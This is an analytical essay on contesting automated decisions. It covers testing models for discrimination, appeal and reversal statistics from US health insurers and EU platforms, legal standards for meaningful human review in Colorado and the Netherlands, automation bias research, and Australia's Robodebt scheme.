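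Maria's CV also lists 25 years of experience, so a 2011 graduation date makes her an implausible candidate, and the model's output may reveal little about how it treats real people in their thirties. Changing one characteristic at a time may also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a system might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man but would still have failed if only their race or only their gender had been different. Testing every combination takes three changes for two characteristics and 31 for five.

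Testing cannot help with every ground for contesting a decision. If the applicant queried the bank's system repeatedly, it would apply the 40% limit consistently, but that would not show that the limit is justified.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can already be read as giving people this kind of access. That reading is uncertain, because the Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation.

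### Gaming and trade secrets

Deployers may object that people would use the tests to learn how to beat the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible combinations of inputs to a model with 10 to 50 inputs. But simple models are easier to map. Someone can find a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range where it might lie, which takes 12 queries for debt payments between 0 and 2,400. The other three inputs in the bank's illustrative model would take about 18 more, so about 30 queries could locate every cut-off for this applicant, as long as nothing else changed.

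Whether that does any harm depends on the inputs. A borrower who learns that payments must fall to 930 can reach that figure by repaying debt, which is what the bank wants, or by hiding a loan, which is difficult if the bank gets its data from a credit agency. The risk is greater where people supply the data themselves or the system looks for fraud. Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests on fraud-detection systems. The proposal also mentions a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications. At that rate, 50 queries would take five months, too long for a test meant to be quick.

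Deployers could also cheat by building a system that detects a test and behaves better during it, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and mandatory logs to catch this.

The test would reveal results but not the formula, which partly answers the objection about trade secrets. But Huang and Grote acknowledge that an outsider with enough queries can reconstruct a model or even infer sensitive information. Limiting queries reduces that risk, but also the applicant's chance of finding the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access may expose company information, but question whether a deployer that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

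Germany offers a partial test of how much secrecy credit scoring needs. In 2022, SCHUFA released an online simulator that produced an example score, not the user's own, but SCHUFA kept the formula secret (Basic Thinking, *score simulator so will die schufa ihr image aufpolieren*, 2022). In March 2026, it introduced a score with published criteria, so people can calculate their own (Fiedler, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). If someone calculates their score from correct facts and gets a different number from SCHUFA's, SCHUFA may have wrong data about them. They can discover this without access to its system.

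SCHUFA's published score uses 12 criteria where the old one used about 100, but the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also runs other models, including one for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA has rejected the criticism (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). A refused borrower could therefore check the published score, find it correct, and still not know which score the lender saw.

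Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 that people should get information about Schufa's old score if it endangers a contract, as taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reports. The score remains in dispute, and four cases now go back to a court in Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

### The skill a test demands

A published formula or an open test does not help people who never use it. Few Germans used their existing right to a free copy of their credit data, which they had to request by post, according to Verivox figures reported by Fiedler (2026). In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, Germany's consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, demands that credit agencies tell people whenever a company reports a missed payment. People would then learn of a false report before it led to a refusal.

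Choosing what to test is harder than reading a result. Huang and Grote compare it to a doctor asking a patient which change in their life might explain a headache. The patient knows all the facts but not which ones matter. Behm knew about the bipolar disorder but might never have connected it with the test. Devising a strategy in an unfamiliar setting is typical of Level 4 numeracy, which about 14% of adults reach.

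*Information That Matters* supports the same conclusion with interviews of 24 people. The researchers recruited them at a job agency and in a housing complex mainly for retired people, and let them ask anything about one of two automated systems before they decided whether to adopt it. The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble finding information and judging how well they understood it, and some tried to rely on others to understand it for them.

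Stewart proposes running standard tests automatically when someone asks for them. A set covering race, sex, age and disability would use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries, and the person would get a report in plain language. Publicly funded testers would help with complicated cases, since in American housing trained testers rather than home seekers run the paired applications that expose discrimination. Nobody has tried any of this with refused applicants, so its success rate is unknown.

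Correcting data requires much less of the applicant. The bank could list the loans that make up its total of 1,032, with a button beside each one marked "I have repaid this". Pressing it would recalculate the ratio and the score and bring up a request for a document as proof. The applicant would only have to recognise one loan and find one bank statement.

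## Deciding to appeal and getting the appeal in

Once the applicant has the bank's list of loans and a statement showing that the kitchen loan is repaid, they still have to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble and get it to the right place before the 30 days run out. American health insurers and online platforms in the EU publish some of the largest counts of refusals and appeals. Most of the people they refuse never appeal, although in several of these systems a large share of appeals succeed.

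### Appeals against American health insurers

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they will pay for a treatment only if they have approved it in advance. The fullest counts come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000. Insurers reversed at least part of the decision in 80.7% of those appeals.

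Insurers have since published percentages for 2025. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage companies reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. This may not be a real drop from 80.7%, because the newer figure covers six companies, leaves out urgent requests, and weights each company by its number of customers instead of its number of appeals.

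Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, is the closest of these systems to a welfare benefit. In 2025, the largest private insurers that manage it refused 14% of ordinary requests and reversed 47% of the refusals that people appealed. The reversal rate ranged from 22% to 81% across companies. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, though KFF describes appeals as rare. These rates may not apply to cash benefits, because a patient often has a doctor who can file the appeal, while someone who loses a disability payment may have to argue the case alone.

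The main counts of refusals and appeals from the marketplaces created by the 2010 Affordable Care Act, where people buy individual health insurance, cover claims for treatment that patients have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of the total. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 165,863 of the refusals appealed. By these counts, about 37% of appeals succeeded, although KFF's own percentage implies 34%.

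The 85 million refusals probably overstate the number of times patients faced an unexpected bill. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. If a clinic sends a new claim instead of correcting the old one, the old one still counts as refused in the data, even when the insurer pays the new one.

KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests, and thinks the technology helps explain why they typically answer within about a day. But the published figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, or show which ones software influenced, so appeals against automated refusals could succeed more or less often than appeals overall.

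### Appeals against online platforms

Automation is easier to see on online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give reasons when they restrict a user's post or account, and handle complaints about those decisions for free. In the act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

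In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions, fully or in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

Calculating the appeal rate also requires the number of decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight platforms with an EU database in which platforms must record each decision. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 258.7 million actions not prompted by a user's report. The 15.4 million complaints it decided equal about 6% of that total. But the database contains only 169.2 million such actions, which would make the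 appeal rate 9%. Platforms may also define a complaint differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

About 91% of TikTok's decisions in the database were fully automated. More recently, Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok's 46.2% reversal rate is therefore the closest of these figures to a success rate for appeals against automated decisions, although it also includes some decisions made by people. Facebook's and Instagram's records are harder to interpret because both platforms reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated.

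Not every platform has a high success rate for appeals. Snapchat reversed its decision in 11.8% of complaints. Apple reversed only eight decisions in 370 appeals about accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*).

A user who loses an internal complaint to the platform can go to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. The Commission gives a lower figure, 52%, for closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

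### What a success rate does not show

The table compares five of these systems, including traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

| System and period | Refusals or restrictions | Appeals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | about 470,000 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
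| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 | about 4,600 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | about 85 million | at least 262,982 | 0.3% | about 37% |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | about 6% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat, second half of 2025 | 19.8 million | 130,767 | 0.7% | 11.8% |

About four in five appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals succeeded, but people appealed only 11.5% of refusals, and these figures give no outcome for the rest. Counting every reversal as an error, the share of all refusals that were wrong could, from these figures alone, be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

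People who appeal may have the strongest cases. A doctor who is sure that a treatment meets the insurer's rules has more reason to spend an hour on the paperwork than one who has doubts. But people may instead appeal because they have more time, more confidence or a more persistent doctor. In that case, the refusals that nobody appealed could be just as doubtful as the ones people did appeal.

The evidence is mixed on whether people appeal only the strongest cases. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overall reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals each year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have fallen, unless the refusals themselves became worse. Of the large companies, Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, at 51%. This suggests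 that people don't appeal only the strongest cases, though Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

Traditional Medicare offers some support for the opposite view. People appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of those appeals.

TikTok's figures show how much the assumption matters. If 46.2% of its 258.7 million actions over six months were wrong, it made about 120 million mistakes. TikTok also reported a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 97.6% of the items its automated systems flagged broke the rules. If that rate held for all its actions, it made about 6 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal alone, so either the precision figure is too high or it measures something different from the number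 of reversals.

A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only with the appeal. Either way, the patient is treated late, but missing documents call for a clearer request form rather than the better decision rule needed to prevent wrong refusals.

### What stops people

Researchers use the term administrative burden for the effort of learning the rules of an official procedure, the effort of complying with them, and psychological effects such as stress and stigma.

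Many people do not know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% believed they did not. The share who knew was 58% in Medicare, 45% in Medicaid and 34% on the marketplaces. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, so higher income does not by itself make people better informed about appeals.

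The DSA's independent dispute bodies have the same problem. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, calls them "Europe's best-kept-secret" and accuses some platforms of wanting to keep them that way, in a statement published by TechBuzz Ireland as *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The centre has an interest in attracting cases, but one dispute for every 3,000 complaints is consistent with that description.

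Appealing can be hard even for people who know the rules. The bank's applicant must combine information from the letter, a web page and a form, and probably fewer than half of adults could do this alone. The applicant must also provide documents, meet the deadline and wait. KFF describes the insurers' process as complicated and time-consuming for both patients and doctors.

Whether people make this effort depends on what they could win. Suppose an insurer refuses a $90 claim and the patient has a 37% chance of winning an appeal. The appeal is worth about $33 on average, too little for many people to spend an evening collecting papers and waiting on the phone. Someone refused an operation has far more to gain. This may explain part of why people appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals but only 0.3% of marketplace claims. The doctor's role probably explains another part, since clinics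 already handle requests for approval.

Stress makes each of these tasks harder, and it often comes from the same event as the refusal. Patients have to argue about treatment while they are ill, and people who lose a benefit have to write an appeal while they are short of money. Stigma is a particular risk when a system flags someone for possible fraud, because appealing means discussing the accusation with the organisation that made it. An appeal can also seem risky because the DSA allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly abuse the complaint system. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, and it reversed about 670,000 decisions in the same period. Some of the suspended users may have sent the same complaint many times, but an honest user who reads about the penalty may decide not to appeal.

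Insurers publish appeal totals for each contract or company, and platforms publish them for each service, so the figures cannot show whether people with less education, another first language or a disability appeal less often. The skills survey gives reason to expect that they do, because low skills are more common among less educated and foreign-born adults. A disability can also make appealing harder, for example when a person who cannot hold a long phone conversation has no other way to appeal. Deployers could test whether some groups appeal less by comparing the age, language and area of the people they refuse with those of the people who appeal.

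### Making the appeal easier

The letter can save people much of the work of learning how to appeal. It should give the last date for an appeal, a direct link or phone number, and one example of what counts as proof. It could also tell people how often appeals succeed. Insurers already have to publish these rates, but KFF found them hard to locate on company websites. A sentence in the letter such as "Last year we changed our decision in 47 of every 100 appeals" would give people the rate when they need it. An individual reader's chance may differ from that rate, and a deployer that reverses few decisions would have to report that too.

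Meta must soon make its appeal route easier to find, which will allow a before-and-after test of the change. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the DSA. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to improve the mechanism legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to make the route easily accessible on Facebook and Instagram.

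Researchers can then compare the number of complaints and the reversal rate with those of 2025. If complaints rise and the reversal rate holds, the people who had not been complaining had cases about as good as those who had. If the reversal rate falls sharply, most of the additional complaints were weak, though some people would still have won reversals they would otherwise have missed. Facebook and Instagram would suit this comparison because Trujillo and colleagues rated their reports joint highest for quality among the eight platforms.

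A pre-filled form makes it easier to appeal. The bank already has the applicant's name, the reference number and the list of loans, so the applicant should not have to copy any of it. Based on the earlier estimates from the skills survey, asking only for a tick beside "I have repaid this loan" could raise the share of adults who succeed alone from about 47% to nearly 84%, though the bank would have to check this with real customers.

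Simpler routes also attract more weak complaints. Platforms received tens of millions of complaints in six months, and YouTube rejected nine in ten of those it received. A deployer can limit the extra work by asking one question that sorts the cases, such as which fact in the letter is wrong, instead of making the form harder for everybody. Penalties for repeated abuse are safer if the deployer explains that good-faith mistakes will not count against anyone.

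A longer deadline mainly helps people who are waiting for documents, such as the bank's list of loans. It may do little for people who put the letter aside and forget it. A text reminder a week before the deadline might help them more.

A phone line or a counter can help people who read slowly or do not read the language of the letter, if a staff member fills in the form during the conversation and reads it back. The phone line also has to work. Most of the auditors' test calls to New York's hotline got lost, and callers whose complaints are lost may reasonably think that they have complained.

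Continuing payment during an appeal matters when a decision takes away something a person already has. A person who loses a disability payment goes without it until the appeal ends, and may have to drop the appeal or spend the time it needs looking for other money. If payment continues, the deployer pays for the delay and has a reason to decide quickly. But people who lose may have to repay the money, and fear of that debt can deter the poorest claimants from appealing. Requiring repayment only from people who gave false information would remove most of that fear, at some cost to the agency. New applicants, such as the bank's customer, have no payment to continue.

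### Review without a request

In American health insurance, rejected appeals reach an independent reviewer far more often when no request is needed. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically. Judging by the number of failed appeals, that would have been about 90,000 cases in 2024. On the marketplaces, customers have to ask for an external review, and they did so in at least 5,881 cases, about 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected. Some of the other 96% did not have that option, because only certain types of claim qualify, but the difference is still very large.

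The prospect of outside review may also improve the insurer's own decision. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that it encourages Medicare Advantage companies to look more closely at appeals. This could help explain why they reverse 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the marketplaces. There is a similar gap within one company, Centene, which reversed more than 90% in Medicare Advantage and 54% on the marketplaces. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid, where there is no automatic outside review, so other differences between companies and programmes matter too.

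Deployers could also review refusals that nobody has appealed, such as all those just short of a cut-off. This would help people who never learn of their rights or cannot complete the form. It works best when the file already contains evidence of the mistake, as when an insurer overlooked a doctor's note. In the bank's case the file itself is wrong, so an automatic review would have to begin by asking the applicant whether the list of loans is right.

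## Getting a real review

Suppose the applicant sends the bank a statement showing that the kitchen loan is repaid. An employee opens the case, sees a score of 48 in red, and confirms the refusal without opening the statement. The bank can truthfully say that a person reviewed the decision.

### Standards for a reviewer

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is meant to exclude this kind of review through its definition of "meaningful human review." The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. In the bank's case, the primary evidence is the applicant's statement,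 not the bank's own entry for the loan.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covered similar ground in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It wrote the draft mainly for staff who step in before a decision, because their involvement determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. But the authority considers the same points relevant to a review that someone requests afterwards. In August 2026, Colorado's Department of Law added detail to the state's definition in its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

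| Condition | Colorado statute | Colorado draft rules, August 2026 | Dutch draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | May approve, change or override | No steering by senior managers, and protection from retaliation | May overrule the system without punishment for an honest mistake |
| Evidence | Relevant primary evidence | The person can say what is wrong and add evidence | All relevant facts, including ones the system never used |
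| Time | No requirement | An answer within 45 days | Enough time for each case, with a warning about daily targets |
| Training | Trained for the review | Training in accuracy, the system's inputs and the subject | Training in how the system works, when it fails and why people trust it too much |
| No default to the output | Required | No automated system may assist the review | Some cases decided without the system, and planted errors to test staff |

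The statute's largest gap is that it sets no minimum time for a review. A 45-day deadline limits how long the applicant waits, but the reviewer may still spend only seconds on the file. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered treatment patients had already received and did not deny anyone care. A bank employee who has to close 100 reviews in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes to read each complaint, match the statement to the loan, correct the record and run the score again.

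Reviewers may also have authority only on paper. The Dutch regulator describes employment offices in Poland where staff could correct the profile that software had assigned to an unemployed person. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, staff changed about 0.6% of profiles.

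Courts can disagree about whether staff made a real difference to a decision. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had decided to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 with no human assessment, as PPC Land reports, and Uber has appealed.

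The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025, according to its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the consultation had asked whether the guidance would be binding or only advice. Hiring will get particular attention, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, plans an enforcement action on recruitment for 2027.

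### What Colorado's draft would give the applicant

Under the August draft, a person who corrects their data can ask for reconsideration, in which the deployer repeats the decision process with the correct data and sends the result. The bank would score its applicant again without the repaid loan.

An applicant who asks for a review without naming an error might get a much less thorough one. Under the draft, the reviewer chooses the type of review that could change the outcome, based on the person's request and circumstances. In one example, a customer asks for a human review after a shop refuses them a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and may stop there without examining the underlying evidence. The bank could treat "please look at this again" the same way, whereas "I have repaid the kitchen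 loan" should lead to a fresh calculation. The quality of the review therefore depends partly on how well the applicant can describe the problem. Giving applicants a list of loans to tick would make their descriptions matter much less.

Colorado also requires a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The August draft would make the deployer prove that a review is not commercially reasonable, using specific evidence about matters such as cost, the harm to the person and the availability of qualified reviewers. It would presume that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. This presumption would probably not cover a refused credit limit.

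The department replaced the August text with an interim draft on 6 October, and both sides still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and that the draft rule demands more. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which Crenshaw's summary leaves out. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the department that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

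In a comment in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. The August draft required a record of the evidence *available* to the reviewer. The bank in the opening example could produce that record and show that the statement was attached, although nobody had opened it. A short written answer to the applicant's specific point would be better proof of what the reviewer considered, and the August draft did require reasons specific to the evidence.

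### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. Training and experience reduce it but do not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were accurate 82% of the time with right suggestions and 45% with wrong ones.

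Deference can also spread discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so accepting any single recommendation could look sensible, and the bias appeared only across many choices. A reviewer who looks at one rejected application would also have difficulty seeing such bias.

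In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. Replacing the software's score with a colleague's recommendation may therefore not make a reviewer more independent.

Professionals with their own evidence sometimes do better than an algorithm. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses an American trial in which a judge received an algorithm's bail recommendations in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm on its own generally did worse than the judge. Accuracy is hard to establish here because nobody can observe what a detained person would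 have done if released.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. This gives some hope for appeals, because an applicant's bank statement gives the reviewer information that the system lacks. But most of these experiments tested people making a decision with advice, not people reviewing a finished decision after a complaint. They show how strongly a displayed result can influence someone's judgement, but they don't give an error rate for appeal staff.

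A deployer can weaken that pull by hiding the result at first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by showing the advice only after they had made their own decision. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less. At the bank, the reviewer could read the complaint, correct the list of loans and work out the ratio before seeing the old score.

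The Dutch regulator recommends checking the reviewers as well. A deployer can count how often reviewers change a result and occasionally plant errors to see whether they notice. A reviewer who changes 2% of results may be rubber-stamping or may be checking a system that is right 98% of the time. Planted errors show which, because the deployer knows the correct result. The regulator also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the system, so they need to know that the test measures the process and will not be used to punish them.

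### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a human will check it, and then blame the human when the tool fails.

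Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

One reply is that some tasks need a person whatever the error rate. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgement as a way to treat each case on its own merits, which a system built on general patterns cannot do. This reply is strongest for unusual cases. In an example from the Dutch regulator, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a manager would see that the worker had been at the dentist. Even so, as Green points out, an employer may still use the manager's presence to justify bad software.

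Others can accept Green's evidence and conclude that oversight needs better design. The Dutch recommendations on time, training and planted errors fit this view, and following them can produce the evidence that Green wants agencies to have. The regulator also accepts part of Green's objection, citing a warning by Green and the researcher Ben Wagner that staff may take the blame for a harmful system. It tells organisations not to make staff responsible for the whole process.

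The applicant needs a review even if Green's proposal becomes law, because public approval before launch would not have found one repaid loan in one customer's file. But if the 40% debt limit is itself unjustified, even a careful reviewer acting as the only safeguard could only make sure it was applied correctly.

### What affected people want

People who receive these decisions care about more than accuracy. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) reports a choice experiment in which people repeatedly chose between reviews that differed in who did them, how they were done and how long they took. The choices showed how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

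In a survey for the same study, people rated a human review they could take part in as the fairest option. In their comments, their reasons included a better chance of a favourable result, having someone fully understand their situation, and dignity. People therefore prefer human review partly because they want to win, which means they are not necessarily good judges of which process is more accurate.

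Participation is probably the easiest of these wishes to meet, and it makes the review more accurate when the applicant knows something the file does not show. A five-minute call in which the reviewer asks which loans the applicant has repaid would do both. Speed is harder because a reviewer needs time to read the evidence. Deployers can reduce this conflict by confirming simple corrections within days and keeping the longer process for cases that require judgement.

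### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even an independent and careful review can leave a fault in place. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for people whom Centrelink, the social security agency, had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, such as a year. When the tax data did not match the person's own reports, and the person gave no explanation that the system accepted, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

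An invented example shows the error. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income while she claims. The system spreads her annual earnings of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits and hidden it. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

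The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, staff usually investigated a mismatch themselves, asking the employer for pay records if necessary. Under Robodebt, Centrelink sent a letter, and the person had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes several years earlier. This was hard for people who had moved, lost their payslips or worked for a business that had since closed. If they did not reply, the system calculated a debt from their average income. Without the investigations, the agency could send far more letters, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week in late 2016.

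Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt and that Centrelink had to find real evidence of fortnightly earnings. These reviews met every condition in the table above. Carney was independent of the agency, could overturn the debts, looked at the evidence and did not defer to the calculation.

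The agency accepted the result for each person but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were published. Carney's level did not publish its decisions, so the next person with the same problem, or their adviser, could not find them. The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law.

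Two Federal Court cases finally made the question public. Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in early 2019, and the agency cancelled it, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato then challenged another debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded. The court declared that her debt had no valid basis. Days earlier, the government had announced it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

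When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost the government about A$565 million more than it recovered or saved. It recommended that the tribunal publish its first-level decisions on social security and that the agencies set up a system to identify those that raise wider legal questions.

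A deployer can build the same step into its own reviews by asking the reviewer whether the error could affect anyone else. When the bank's reviewer finds the repaid kitchen loan still on file, the answer depends on why it is still there. A typing mistake affects one customer, but if the lender's monthly update leaves out closed loans, the bank should search for every customer it refused while using that data and recalculate their results without waiting for them to appeal.

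## Supervising a whole system instead of one decision

A reviewer can sometimes spot a fault in a whole system from a single file. Anyone who followed Robodebt's arithmetic for one claimant could see that averaging income would also give wrong results for others with uneven incomes. Other faults lie in how often a system errs and for whom, and finding them requires examining many cases together. The deployer's staff and organisations that bring complaints can do this, and affected people can take part.

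### How many cases it takes to see a bias

Suppose the bank's system refuses 5% of qualified applicants in group A and 10% in group B. Qualified applicants are those the bank would accept if it had the right data and applied its rules correctly. An appeal can correct one wrong refusal, but it cannot show that the system makes this mistake twice as often in group B.

Among 20 qualified people from each group, the system would wrongly refuse one in group A and two in group B on average. In about 39% of samples this small, chance would leave group B with no more wrong refusals than group A. The table shows how the results change with more cases. Its last column gives the chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the two rates are equal.

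| Qualified people checked in each group | Expected wrong refusals, group A | Expected wrong refusals, group B | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 27% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 48% |
| 435 | 22 | 44 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 99% |

Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which here takes about 870 files. If group B makes up only a tenth of qualified applicants, a random sample needs roughly 2,000 to 3,000 files, depending on the test. Testing whether the system mainly harms women in group B takes even more files.

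The files must include people whom the bank approved, because refusals alone don't show how often the system wrongly refuses qualified people. Complaints are an even worse guide, because groups may appeal at different rates. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 qualified people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. If 10% of the wrongly refused people in group A appeal but only 5% of those in group B do, the bank receives five justified appeals from each group and sees no difference.

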